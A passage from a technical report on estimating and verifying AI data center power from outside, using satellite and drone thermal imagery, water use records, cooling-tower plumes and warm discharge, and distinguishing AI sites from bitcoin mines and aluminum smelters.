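Cloud blocks all of these sensors. If a site is under cloud two-thirds of the time, the Landsat pair will get a clear view about once every 24 days. Haze and humidity also reduce the apparent contrast on days that look clear. *HeatMat* (2026), which describes a simulator of city temperatures, compares its results with a Landsat image of Detroit. The patterns of warm and cool areas were similar, but the absolute temperatures differed, which the paper attributes to the image not being calibrated or corrected for the atmosphere and emissivity. Comparing a suspect building with its neighbors in the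 same image is more reliable than using its absolute temperature.

### A warm bitcoin mine and a cold data center

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-meter thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company says that distinct heat patterns across the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards clearly show which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. That is believable for rows of equipment at this resolution. A large air-cooled chiller is about 12 meters long and a little over 2 meters wide, so it would appear as a streak a few pixels long, and its individual fans would be too small to see.

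SatVu also called the image "near-real-time". *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, says it was probably taken in 2023, since HotSat-1 failed that December and SatVu had no other satellite. SatVu did not name the facility, but the article notes that Rockdale has a mine, owned by Riot Platforms, that uses 700 MW. SatVu's announcement gives no capture date, temperatures or estimate of power. Rockdale would have been a good test of the method if SatVu had compared the image with the owner's records of which buildings were drawing electricity that day, but it didn't, so outsiders can't check whether the parts it calls dormant really were.

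SatVu's first images from HotSat-2 have a similar limitation. In *First light, real insight* (2026), SatVu reports that the satellite imaged the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on April 25, 2026, two days before the government announced that the refinery had made its first products from domestic crude oil. However, SatVu chose the example, and a refinery's furnaces are hundreds of degrees hotter than anything on the roof of a data center.

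Better evidence comes from the Vineland data center in New Jersey, where the AI cloud company Nebius plans six units of 50 MW each. An industry database listed the first as operational since October 2025 and the second since February 2026. SynMax, a company that sells data on energy and construction, flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site on March 9, 2026. According to SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026), the first building looked complete, with cooling units installed across its roof, but those cooling units were uniformly cold in the thermal images. The second was still a steel frame.

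An analyst who counted the cooling units on a satellite photograph would have credited the first building with its full 50 MW. SynMax is promoting its own drone service and published no temperatures, but its conclusion is hard to dispute if the images are as described, because 50 MW of heat cannot pass through rooftop coolers without warming them. Cold coolers are more informative than warm ones because they rule out any substantial flow of heat by that route, whereas warm coolers are compatible with anything from a partial test to full load. The analyst does need to know that the heat has no other way out, such as a pipe to a river.

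A drone has to fly close to the building, which a state with an undeclared site would be very unlikely to allow. HotSat-2 might be able to repeat the observation from orbit at a site the size of Vineland. This would be harder with Landsat, because much of the heat it measures in daytime comes from the sun warming roofs and pavement.

### The "data heat island" and the effect of paving a field

A widely reported study shows how easily that effect can be mistaken for waste heat. In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) used land surface temperatures measured from 2004 to 2024 by MODIS, a NASA satellite sensor. They matched these to a database of more than 11,000 data centers and kept the 8,472 outside dense cities, to exclude heat from other human activities. For each site they took the average surface temperature in the months after operations began and subtracted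 the average over the five years before.

The surface was 2.07 degrees warmer on average, ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 degrees. The result hardly changed whether the baseline was one year or ten. The researchers found an average increase of 1 degree as far as 4.5 kilometers away and some effect out to 10 kilometers. They counted up to 343 million people within that area. If waste heat caused the warming, free satellite data would be enough to find data centers worldwide.

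But the calculation compares each place only with its own past. Building a data center usually means replacing grass or soil with roofs, roads and parking lots, which get hotter in the sun whether or not there are computers inside. Marinoni and colleagues did not compare their sites with warehouses built at the same time, and they describe no correction for changes in land cover, so their method cannot separate the heat given off by computers from the warming caused by construction.

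The blogger Andy Masley estimated how much new roofs and pavement could raise the temperature in the satellite data. On a sunny day, these surfaces are 20 to 35 degrees warmer than grass. Each MODIS pixel is 500 meters wide and covers 250,000 square meters. If a developer covers 25,000 square meters of a pixel with surfaces 20 degrees warmer than what was there before, the pixel's average temperature rises by 2 degrees, the same increase the study found.

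To estimate the warming from waste heat, Masley assumed that all the heat from a 100 MW data center spread evenly over the ground within 1.6 kilometers, which gives 12.5 watts per square meter. An outdoor surface loses at least 10 watts per square meter for every degree it warms, so that much heat would not sustain the 1.5 degrees of warming that the study reports at that distance. Since most of the heat rises or blows away, Masley estimates the real contribution at 0.02 to 0.05 degrees.

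The mismatch is larger for the data centers in the study. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, says most of them are facilities of around 10 to 20 MW that predate the AI boom. If all the heat from a 20 MW site stayed on the ground within 4.5 kilometers, it would warm that ground by about 0.03 degrees, but the study reports a full degree. Judge also concludes that roofs and parking lots are enough to explain the warming. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and so has an interest in the answer, but this does not affect the arithmetic. The measurements in Phoenix also suggest that the sites' heat does not explain the warming, since they showed warm air only within about 500 meters of much larger sites.

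Warm cooling equipment inside the pixel raises the pixel's temperature a little more, but Masley's calculation leaves this out. The example site's 10,000 square meters of equipment, 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings, would raise the temperature of a MODIS pixel by 0.4 degrees. A 15 MW site with proportionally less equipment would raise it by 0.05 degrees.

Neither explanation fits the timing of the warming. The average temperature jumps in the month that operations begin and then stays flat, but paving and roofing happen earlier, over many months, and operators usually fill a data center with computers gradually. Masley at first suggested that builders finish the roof last, but withdrew this after hearing from people who know construction, and now calls the jump "a deep mystery". Unreliable start dates would not explain it either, because they would make the average change look more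 gradual.

The smallest increase is also odd. Weather alone often makes a month at a given place a degree or more warmer or cooler than usual, so among thousands of sites, some should have been cooler after opening than before, whatever effect the data centers had. Marinoni and colleagues report none. This suggests a problem in how they processed the data, though checking that would require the data.

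An inspector can separate the effects of construction from those of operation by comparing images of the same building taken after construction has finished. Vineland's first building already had its roof in March 2026 but was not yet giving off heat. If a later image taken in similar weather shows warm coolers, new paving cannot be the reason.

### Waiting for a cold, clear night

Sunlight can make thermal images misleading even when the land cover stays the same. If dark roofs are as much warmer than grass as Masley's figures imply, 1,000 square meters of dark roof can raise a Landsat pixel's temperature by 2 to 3.5 degrees on a sunny day. The same area of working equipment raised it by only 1.5 degrees in the earlier example. An ordinary warehouse could therefore look more active than a data center in a mid-morning image.

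After sunset the roof cools quickly, and on a clear night it can get colder than the air because it radiates heat to the sky. Idle cooling units do the same, while units with hot liquid inside stay warm. The best time to take an image is therefore the last few hours before dawn, when thick concrete has also lost most of the heat it absorbed during the day.

Winter also makes the heat easier to see, because the sun is weaker, the nights are longer, and the computers give off as much heat as in summer. But the operator may need only some of the coolers in cold weather, so a few warm units among many cold ones could mean either a half-empty building or a full one on a cold night. A summer image would help tell these apart, since a full building would then need most of its units. Wind cools exposed surfaces and can weaken the contrast in any season.

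Night images also make deception harder for the operator. Turning off the fans before a satellite passes would not hide the heat for long, because liquid from the computers would keep heating the coils. The operator would also have to stop the computers or temporarily store their heat. That may be feasible for the few minutes when a single satellite passes on a known schedule, but it becomes expensive if several satellites pass at different hours.

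### Does a steady temperature identify a data center?

Scher and Thiergart proposed a different use of repeated images, recognizing a working data center by how little its temperature varies through the day. They offered no measurements, and the variation a satellite would see depends on which surface it measures.

The computer rooms probably stay at a steady temperature, but they are indoors, and a thermal image shows the roof above them, which might be 30 degrees warmer in the afternoon than before dawn, like any other roof. The cooling equipment is outdoors, but its temperature depends on how the fans are run. Suppose the air around a dry cooler goes from 10 degrees at night to 30 in the afternoon. If the fans turn at a constant speed, the coils stay a fixed amount above the air temperature, so they also swing by 20 degrees. If the operator slows the fans at night to keep the liquid at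 40 degrees, the coils stay close to 40 around the clock. The site rejects the same heat in both cases, so a steady temperature mostly reflects how the operator controls the fans.

The surface temperature of a deep pond may also change by only a few degrees in a day, and a refrigerated warehouse also runs its cooling day and night. A test based only on steady temperature would flag both and miss a data center whose fans run at constant speed.

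The available sensors are also not well suited to the test. Landsat normally takes its images at the same time of day, so they show little of the daily temperature range. ECOSTRESS samples different hours, but it takes weeks to cover a full day, the weather changes in that time, and its pixels mix equipment with roof.

Scher and Thiergart's underlying idea is sound, because computers that run all night leave evidence that a sunlit roof does not. A more reliable test would compare the temperature of the cooling equipment with that of the idle surfaces around it. If the equipment is warmer on several clear nights, weeks apart, it is carrying heat from something that runs continuously, which could be a data center, a bitcoin mine or a chemical plant.

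### Sites that a state has hidden

Wasil and colleagues were more optimistic about using infrared to find concealed sites, because AI chips generate heat signatures that are "difficult to mask".

An infrared camera cannot detect hot chips through a roof. Suppose the computer hall is at 25°C, the air outside is at 5°C, and the roof is well insulated, letting through a quarter of a watt per square meter for each degree of difference. Five watts then reach each square meter of the outer surface. Since that surface loses at least 10 watts per square meter for every degree it warms, the heat from the hall warms it by half a degree at most. Ordinary differences between roofing materials are larger than that, so an operator needs to hide only the cooling equipment from an infrared camera.

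The claim holds up well against simple concealment. Camouflage netting over a yard of dry coolers may be all that a photograph shows. But the thousands of cubic meters of warm air passing through the netting each second will heat it, so a sharp thermal image taken at night should show a large warm patch with no visible cause. A solid cover would force the air out at the sides, where it would warm the edges of the openings and perhaps the ground nearby.

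Infrared is less promising for finding a site that nobody suspects. Landsat covers whole countries for free, but the example patch of equipment raises the temperature of a Landsat pixel by only a degree or two, and most of the images are taken in mid-morning, when sunlit roofs raise it by more. SatVu's images are sharp enough, but somebody has to decide where to point the satellite, so the analyst usually needs a lead first, such as a new power line or an unexplained substation, and can then order a night image to check it.

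Both methods also assume that the heat comes out near the computers. If the operator pipes it to a lake or river, the outdoor equipment at the site can stay cold while the computers run at full power, so analysts would need to examine the surface of the water instead.

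## Checking water supply, vapor and warm discharge

A site's heat determines how much water it needs, whether it evaporates water in cooling towers or uses once-through cooling, so an analyst who knows the water use can estimate the site's power in megawatts. A site cooled only by air leaves no such evidence, and companies are now deliberately building AI data centers this way.

### How much water 120 megawatts takes

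Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.45 megajoules. The example site would have to evaporate about 49 kilograms a second, or 4,200 cubic meters a day, to reject all 120 MW this way.

It would have to take in more than that, because the minerals dissolved in the water do not evaporate. They stay behind in the tower, and if they build up too far, they corrode the equipment or coat it with scale. Operators therefore drain some of the concentrated water, which engineers call blowdown, and replace it with fresh. The ratio of water supplied to water drained is the number of cycles of concentration. At five cycles, the water in the tower holds about five times as much dissolved mineral as the supply. The Federal Energy Management Program's *Cooling Towers*, a US government fact sheet, gives the relationship:

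blowdown = evaporation ÷ (cycles of concentration − 1)

At five cycles, the example site drains about 1,050 cubic meters a day and takes in about 5,300, or 1.4 million US gallons. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's manual *WaterSense at Work* (2012), many towers run at only two to four cycles, though six or more may be possible. The example site would need 8,500 cubic meters a day at two cycles and 5,100 at six.

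Actual sites usually use less water on average. On a cool day, a cooling tower sheds part of its heat by warming the air instead of evaporating water, and few sites run at full capacity all year. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* estimates that a conventional site with cooling towers uses 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year, about half the rate calculated here.

Once-through cooling needs far more water than cooling towers but returns nearly all of it. If the water warms by 10 degrees, the flow of 2.9 cubic meters a second calculated earlier comes to about 250,000 cubic meters a day, 47 times what the towers take in. An operator who limited the warming to 3 degrees to make the discharge harder to detect would have to pump nearly 10 cubic meters a second.

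For comparison, Latitude Media reports that Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used about 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40 percent of the city's water. Cardinal News (2026), a Virginia news site, used Google's environmental report for Council Bluffs, Iowa, the company's largest water user, and a supply contract for a planned site in Botetourt County, Virginia. The figure for xAI's Colossus comes from utility bills described in the Daily Memphian's *What a year’s worth of xAI power bills tell us* (2025).

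| Site | Cubic meters a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis | 1,400 | Peak billing period in 2025 |
| Example site, cooling towers | 5,300 | Full load, five cycles |
| Google, The Dalles | 5,700 | Average for 2025 |
| Google, Botetourt County | 7,600 | Contracted supply |
| Google, Council Bluffs | 18,000 | Average for 2025 |
| Example site, once-through | 250,000 | Full load, 10-degree rise |
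| Nuclear plant generating 1,000 MW, once-through | 4,100,000 | 2,000 MW of waste heat, 10-degree rise |

The example site's towers would use as much water as a small town. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, a study of data centers and US public water systems by Han, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that planners in one Indiana district allow 500 gallons a day per home. At that rate, the site's 1.4 million gallons a day would supply 2,800 homes. In the last national survey, from 2006, US water systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average of only 0.84 million gallons a day to spare. A site like this would therefore force many towns to expand their waterworks, which takes years and is hard to conceal.

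### From water bills to megawatts

Most of the difference between the water a site receives and the water it sends to the sewer has evaporated. Some utilities already record this difference, because they base sewer charges on the volume supplied and EPA suggests that cooling tower owners ask for a deduction for evaporated water. Multiplying the mass of evaporated water by 2.45 megajoules per kilogram gives the heat it carried away.

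The result is only a minimum, since heat can also leave by other routes. At Colossus, it would be far too low. The Daily Memphian found that the site's water use peaked at about 381,000 gallons a day in August 2025, although early projections had exceeded a million. Evaporating all of that water would have removed about 41 MW of heat, while the site's published capacity was 300 MW. Its air-cooled chillers presumably removed most of the rest.

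Utility records can also help an analyst find an unidentified site, because data centers use water in an unusual pattern. Han and colleagues found that they typically evaporate 70 to 90 percent of the water they take, compared with an average of about 12 percent for public water supplies. Their demand also rises steeply in hot weather. Most other customers use 1.5 to 2.5 times their average on their peak day, and a data center with cooling towers uses about 2.2 times its average. The ratio is higher for data centers with dry coolers that use evaporation only on hot days, and the researchers estimated it at 6.5 or more for one such site in Iowa. That site used little water in the cooler months but was still its utility's largest customer in 2024 and 2025. A golf course can show the same summer peak and send as little water to the sewer, so an inspector can use the pattern to choose which addresses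 to visit, but not as proof.

Contracts and permits are less reliable evidence of water use than meters because operators reserve enough water for their worst-case day. Han and colleagues describe an AI data center in Wisconsin, which *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) identifies as Microsoft's, that requested 700,000 gallons a day but expects to average 23,000. Han and colleagues also estimate that evaporative cooling for 100 MW of IT power requires a reservation of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day. If three-quarters of the upper figure evaporated, as they assume, it would remove about 200 MW of heat. Such a site produces far less than that, so an analyst who treated the reservation as actual use would greatly overestimate the site's heat output.

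The stated purpose of a water request may also be in doubt. When the developer of another Wisconsin data center requested 1.2 million gallons a day, early reports said the water was for cooling, but the developer later said it was for fighting fires.

A permit does not show that anyone has built the equipment, either. A fact sheet from the State of Tennessee (2025) describes a plant that would purify up to 13.5 million gallons of treated sewage a day for three industrial customers, including xAI and a gas-fired power station. According to Wastewater Digest, the project began in October 2025 but stopped in 2026 while xAI put its resources into a second Memphis data center. The company has promised to restart it in 2027. Such documents are still useful for identifying customers and locations.

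All these records come from a country where reporters can demand them, and even there Google's water use in The Dalles became public only after a legal dispute between the city and *The Oregonian*. A state with an undeclared site could withhold them. It could also avoid the public system by drilling wells or building a river intake. American data centers rarely do this, partly because of environmental reviews and water rights, which a government could waive for itself. An agreement would therefore need to give inspectors access to meters, pumps and sewers on the ground. A sewer sample could show that a cooling tower was running, because blowdown contains concentrated minerals and the chemicals that operators add to prevent corrosion and kill microbes, but it would not show what the tower was cooling.

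### Pipes, ponds and plumes

Satellite images show little of the water supply for cooling towers. The example site's 5,300 cubic meters a day would fit through a pipe 23 centimeters wide at a typical speed of 1.5 meters a second. Builders would bury the pipe, so an analyst would have to notice the trench in images taken before the grass grew back. A treatment plant is easier to spot because it has round tanks and open basins, but town sewage works have them too. A desert site with no sewer might send its blowdown to evaporation ponds. If the ponds lost 5 millimeters of water a day, the example site would need about 21 hectares of them.

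Once-through cooling needs bigger structures. The operator has to screen out fish and debris at the intake, install large pumps, and place the intake and outlet apart so that warm water does not flow straight back in. A sharp satellite image would usually show a pumphouse on the bank or a channel cut into it, but the pipes can be underground. An operator could also draw water through a power station's existing intake and leave no new structure on the shore.

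In cold weather, a visible plume can reveal a cooling tower. The tower's invisible water vapor condenses into fog when its warm, damp air mixes with cold air. For example, if air leaves the tower at 25 degrees Celsius with 20 grams of vapor per kilogram and mixes equally with freezing air that carries 3, the mixture is at about 12.5 degrees and contains 11.5 grams per kilogram. Air at that temperature can hold only about 9. The excess forms droplets, which appear in a satellite photograph as a white plume, often with a shadow beside it. On a dry 35-degree afternoon, the mixture can hold all its vapor, so the same tower has no visible plume.

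A plume is good evidence that a tower is rejecting heat, and its absence on a cold, damp morning suggests that the tower is idle. This is why Epoch AI looked for vapor at Horinger. But the plume's size is a poor measure of power because humidity and wind change it from hour to hour. Some towers prevent most of the plume by warming their exhaust with dry heat before releasing it. Airports and towns sometimes ask for these towers so that the plume does not block the view, and a state could buy them to hide a plume.

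### Warm water and missing ice

Warm water can be easier to find from space than warm machinery because it spreads over a much larger area. A lake's surface loses roughly 30 watts per square meter for each degree it warms above its natural temperature. A lake would need about one square kilometer of surface 4 degrees warmer than normal, or four square kilometers 1 degree warmer, to release 120 MW. One square kilometer covers about a hundred of Landsat's thermal pixels, whereas the cooling equipment in the earlier comparison raised a single pixel by 1.5 degrees.

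Rivers dilute the heat, so the example site would warm a river carrying 30 cubic meters a second by only about 1 degree once the water had fully mixed. At 300 cubic meters a second, the increase would be 0.1 degrees, too little to distinguish from natural variation. Near the outlet, the warm water usually forms a strip along the bank before it mixes. This strip may be narrower than one Landsat pixel, but SatVu's 3.5-meter images could show it. An analyst should compare the water upstream and downstream on the same night, because sunshine warms shallow water and a sewage outfall can also form a warm strip.

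Where rivers and lakes freeze, ordinary photographs may be enough to reveal warm discharge. Open water just above freezing loses very roughly 250 watts per square meter to air at minus 10 degrees. At that rate, the example site could keep about half a square kilometer free of ice, or nearly 5,000 Sentinel-2 pixels. Radar satellites can usually distinguish ice from open water through cloud and in the dark, which helps in the far north. Rapids and springs also keep water open, but winter images from before the suspect building existed can rule them out. A new opening in the ice that returns each winter, downstream of a building with no declared source of heat, would justify an inspection.

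Operators can weaken these signs by releasing the water at depth or into a strong current. A site that shares a power station's outlet is even harder to detect. If the station discharges 2,000 MW of heat, the example site would add only 6 percent, and the station's own output varies by more than that.

### Why low water use proves nothing

Some very large data centers use hardly any water. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026), in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, found that 65 facilities, mostly belonging to Google and Microsoft, used from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day. About 9 percent used less than the average large American office building, and 28 percent used less than the average large hospital. According to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*, Amazon used 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour in 2025 and Google used 1.15. At those average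 rates, a data center with 100 MW of IT power would use about 290 cubic meters a day at Amazon and 2,800 at Google.

A closed loop with dry coolers or air-cooled chillers can bring water consumption close to zero, because the same liquid circulates for years. If the liquid in the example site's loop took five minutes to circulate, the loop would hold about 860 cubic meters. Thirty tanker trucks could fill it, and it would then need only small top-ups.

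Microsoft adopted a design of this kind in August 2024 and said it would save more than 125 million liters of water a year per data center (Microsoft, 2024). That is about 340 cubic meters a day, a twelfth of what the example site's towers would evaporate, so Microsoft's typical data center was already using little water. Data Center Dynamics reported that the company planned pilots in Phoenix, Arizona, and Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026, with wider use from late 2027.

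A data center announced as using "zero water" may still use some on hot days. Han and colleagues describe a one-gigawatt data center under construction in Indiana whose owner promises a closed loop that "will use zero water for a majority of the year", but it has secured 8 million gallons a day for the hottest days. The Wisconsin site that averages 23,000 gallons uses dry coolers for its AI servers and evaporative cooling only for its other servers, for at most 480 hours a year.

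Newer servers reduce even this need because they can run on hotter liquid. NVIDIA's Rubin servers accept coolant at 45 degrees and return it at about 55. When chief executive Jensen Huang presented them in January 2026, he said that with water this warm "no water chillers are necessary", according to Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia*. However, NVIDIA allows that some climates might need chillers for perhaps 1 percent of the year. Andrew Chien, who directs a computing research center, told Fortune (2026) that zero water use is unrealistic, but that liquid cooling will greatly reduce the need for water, at a high price. A state that wanted to avoid both water and chillers could slow its computers on the few hottest afternoons. Older chips can also be cooled without evaporating water by using air-cooled chillers.

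### More fans instead of water

Dry cooling requires more outdoor equipment than cooling towers do. Google's 14 towers in Omaha have two fans each and can together reject about 210 MW, or 7.5 MW per fan. At that rate, the example site needs 16 large fans. Dry coolers like those at Microsoft's Fairwater reject about 2.6 MW per fan, so the site would need about 47 slightly larger fans, with 3.6 times the total fan area. A state that uses dry cooling to eliminate the water records and vapor plume therefore has much more equipment visible to satellites.

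It may also use more electricity. Han and colleagues compared two Nevada data centers owned by the same company and found that the one that mostly avoided evaporation had an average PUE 6 to 10 percent higher. At the example site, that would add 8 to 12 MW of power and the same amount of heat. WaterWorld's *Google expands water stewardship efforts as data center growth increases pressure* cites a similar figure from Google, roughly 10 percent in some regions. The extra electricity goes largely to running compressors and fans harder in hot weather, so servers that accept 45-degree coolant should reduce it.

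Hotter coolant also lets each outdoor cooler reject more heat. A dry cooler's capacity is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the liquid entering it and the outdoor air. On a 35-degree day, raising the liquid from 45 to 55 degrees doubles that difference from 10 to 20 degrees, so the same cooler can reject about twice as much heat. An analyst who estimated a new site's power using the capacity per fan at older sites could therefore underestimate it by half. The hotter coils would also stand out more in a thermal image taken at night.

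## Telling AI heat from bitcoin mining and aluminum smelting

A cooling yard that stays warm night after night may belong to a bitcoin mine or an aluminum smelter instead of an AI data center. Bitcoin mines also fill buildings with computers, and smelters draw hundreds of megawatts through the same kind of high-voltage lines. An analyst can usually recognize a smelter from one good photograph. Mines are harder to tell apart from AI sites, especially the newest ones, which use nearly the same cooling equipment.

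### Why AI chips sit so close together

Training a large AI model splits one calculation among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange partial results. In NVIDIA's main system of 2026, the Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 chips share one cabinet, or rack, and work as a single machine. NVIDIA says each chip's links carry 3.6 terabytes a second, enough to fill a typical laptop's drive in a third of a second.

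Inside the cabinet, these links run over copper, which weakens a signal more the faster it changes and the farther it travels. In *Vera Rubin*, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) describe links that span about a meter and say the previous generation's cabinet already had about 5,000 copper cables at its back. Optical fiber would carry the signals farther, but the parts that convert electricity to light cost money and use power, so the cheapest way to connect the chips is to put them within about a meter of one another.

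NVIDIA mounts four chips in a tray about 4.4 centimeters high and stacks 18 trays in a cabinet. Each chip can draw 2,300 watts, and the main boards in one tray draw about 9.6 kilowatts, about as much as an entire cabinet in an ordinary data center.

### Why that much heat needs liquid

The silicon in each of these chips covers about 16 square centimeters, so it gives off about 140 watts per square centimeter, roughly twenty times as much as an electric stove ring at full power. Cooling such a chip with air requires tall metal fins that spread the heat over a large surface. NVIDIA's air-cooled server for eight H100s is about 36 centimeters high, partly to make room for these fins, which would not fit in a 4.4-centimeter tray.

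Fan power is also a problem because, in a cabinet of a given size, it grows roughly with the cube of the airflow. Suppose the fans in a 10-kilowatt cabinet use 300 watts. A 120-kilowatt cabinet of the same size would need 12 times as much air and about 1,700 times the fan power, or 520 kilowatts, more than four times what its computers use. Letting the air warm twice as much would halve the airflow, but the fans would still need 65 kilowatts.

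Water avoids both problems. A flow of about 5.4 liters a second can cool a 227-kilowatt cabinet if the water warms by 10°C. Chu and colleagues expect 2-inch connectors to be wide enough for the next generation.

NVIDIA has moved from air to liquid cooling in stages. In its previous systems, the GB200 and GB300, liquid removes about 85 percent of the heat from the computing trays and air removes the rest. For a 130-kilowatt cabinet, that leaves about 20 kilowatts for air to remove, twice the heat of an ordinary cabinet. The Vera Rubin trays have no fans. The building still needs some air conditioning, and NVIDIA's planning guide shows a separate, cooler loop for equipment that relies on air. An AI site may therefore have two kinds of outdoor machines running at different temperatures.

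Rack power density, the electrical power that one cabinet uses, has risen quickly. The table shows how many cabinets would together use the example site's 100 MW of IT power.

| System | Power per cabinet | Cabinets for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data center | about 10 kW | 10,000 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | about 35 kW on average | 2,900 |
| NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | 120 to 140 kW | 710 to 830 |
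| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 156 to 227 kW | 440 to 640 |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra, as planned in 2025 | 600 kW | 170 |

The range for Vera Rubin comes from three operating modes listed in an October 2026 NVIDIA datasheet, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026). Operators set the power limit in software, so the same hardware can give off 45 percent more heat at one setting than at another. Chu and colleagues report that several large operators have run their chips below full power to get more computing from each watt.

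NVIDIA's next cabinet, Kyber, will hold 144 larger chips. The 600-kilowatt figure comes from the company's chief executive, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. NVIDIA has since redesigned the cabinet, and Lockwood notes that it did not restate the power when it showed the new version in 2026. The date is also disputed. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relayed a claim of circuit board problems, which NVIDIA denied, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026). In December, Voltgrid News still gave the second half of 2027. Chu and colleagues describe an industry roadmap that reaches a megawatt per cabinet within a couple of years.

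Huawei's system spreads 384 processors over 16 cabinets and connects them with optical fiber, so each cabinet uses only 35 kilowatts, far less than NVIDIA's. An operator can still cool such a cabinet with air by fitting a water-cooled radiator in its back door. An analyst looking at a site in China should therefore not assume that AI requires 100-kilowatt cabinets.

Cabinet density mostly affects what happens indoors, because the site has to reject the same heat whether it comes from 440 cabinets or 10,000, although dense cabinets put nearly all of it into liquid. According to Chu and colleagues, most operators of NVIDIA's previous generation of servers supply water at 20 to 30 degrees Celsius, and it leaves the computers at 40 to 50. Water from the newest servers may return at up to 65 degrees.

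### How a bitcoin mine gets rid of heat

A bitcoin mine does a much simpler calculation. Mining machines run numbers through a formula until one gives a low enough result, and the first machine to find one adds the next batch of transactions to bitcoin's shared record. Each chip works independently and needs very little data, so the operator has no technical reason to put the chips close together.

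Errors also matter less in bitcoin mining than in AI training. A miner whose chip makes an error loses one guess out of trillions, while an undetected error in an AI chip can spoil a training run. Miners can therefore run their chips hot, often at 70 to 85°C, cool them with outdoor air even on a summer afternoon, and replace the ones that fail.

Cost explains most of the other differences. Epoch AI estimates that Core42's AI buildings at Lake Mariner cost $2.2 billion for 58 MW of IT power, or $38 million per megawatt, including the chips. Mining machines cost very roughly $1 million per megawatt. If the power fails for an hour, a mine loses an hour's income and then resumes mining. An AI operator loses any work since the last saved copy, and much more expensive equipment stands idle. Most mines therefore have no backup generators, and some earn money by shutting down when the grid is short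 of power.

The simplest bitcoin mines are long sheds or shipping containers. A typical air-cooled mining machine is about the size of a shoebox, draws around 3.5 kilowatts, and has its own fans. Operators stack thousands of them on shelves. The fans pull in outdoor air through filters on one side and blow hot air into a space on the other, where it escapes through the roof ridge or the far wall. In hot, dry places, the incoming air may first pass through wet pads that cool it by evaporation. From above, an analyst sees narrow parallel buildings with long openings and transformers between them, but no yard of cooling equipment, because the air flowing through the shed removes the heat. In a thermal image, the heat should appear along the vents.

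A mine of this kind needs as much air, and openings as large, as an air-cooled AI site of the same power.

Some operators instead use immersion cooling, in which the machines sit in tanks of oil that does not conduct electricity. Pumps send the warm oil to a heat exchanger, and a water loop carries the heat to dry coolers or cooling towers outside. The oil protects the machines from dust and lets the operator run them harder, which can justify the cost of the tanks when electricity is cheap or the climate is hot.

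Other mining machines have water-cooled metal plates much like those in AI servers. The newest models draw about 11 kilowatts each and slide into standard cabinets, so ten make a 110-kilowatt rack. They can accept warm water, which the operator can cool with the same dry coolers an AI site would use. From outside, such a mine is a closed building with liquid pipes and rows of fans, and it releases heat at the same 30 to 60 degrees. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that even the Rockdale mine in SatVu's thermal image had what the company called rooftop chillers.

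### A smelter turns half its electricity into heat

An aluminum smelter passes a current of several hundred thousand amperes through cells of molten salt at about 960 degrees Celsius. The current splits alumina dissolved in the salt into aluminum and oxygen. Molten aluminum collects at the bottom of the cells, and the oxygen burns away the carbon blocks that bring the current in.

Smelting aluminum takes roughly 13 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne. AlCircle's *The geography of green aluminium* puts the world's smelting at up to about 950 terawatt-hours a year, and SMM's *H1 2025* puts output at 36.5 million tonnes in the first half of 2025, or about 73 million a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 13, which is rough because the two sources may not count exactly the same things. Individual smelters mostly use between 13 and 15. The industry's statistics, as defined in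 the International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity*, exclude the power used to cast the metal and make the carbon blocks.

The reaction uses about 6.3 of the 13 megawatt-hours, including the energy that heats the materials to the temperature of the cell. The rest becomes waste heat. Very roughly, a third to a half of this escapes through the sides of the cells, whose steel shells are often 250 to 400 degrees. Operators want this loss because it freezes a crust of salt on the inside of each wall, which protects the wall from the molten salt. Fans draw off gas at 100 to 150 degrees, which carries away perhaps another third. Most of the remainder leaves through the top of the cell.

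In an aluminum smelter, the cells stand side by side in long rows called potlines, in halls that are often a kilometer long. Air enters each hall at the bottom, rises past the cells' hot shells, and leaves through a vent that runs the length of the roof. The cells' gas contains toxic fluorides, so wide ducts carry it to a filter plant. An analyst can see the halls, the roof vents, the ducts, and the filter plant with its silos and stacks.

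At 300 degrees, a steel shell radiates about 13 times as much as the surrounding ground does at 25. But most shells are under a roof, and the air leaving the vent may be only 20 or 30 degrees warmer than outside air, so a satellite image does not always show how hot the source is. The exhaust ducts are a better target. A large surface at 100 degrees would rule out computers as the heat source, since the liquid in their cooling loops is well below that, but it could still belong to an AI site with its own gas turbines, whose exhaust is much hotter.

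Freight identifies a smelter even more clearly. A smelter that rejected 120 MW of heat would draw about 240 MW and make some 160,000 tonnes of aluminum a year from about 310,000 tonnes of alumina. Moving both would take around 50 loads a day in 25-tonne trucks, or the equivalent by rail or ship. A computing site needs deliveries when its operator installs or replaces computers, but no daily supply of raw material.

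### Heat per square meter of building

At real sites, the difference in heat output for a building's size between AI data centers and bitcoin mines or aluminum smelters is smaller than AI's high rack power density might suggest. In some comparisons, the AI building gives off less heat for its size.

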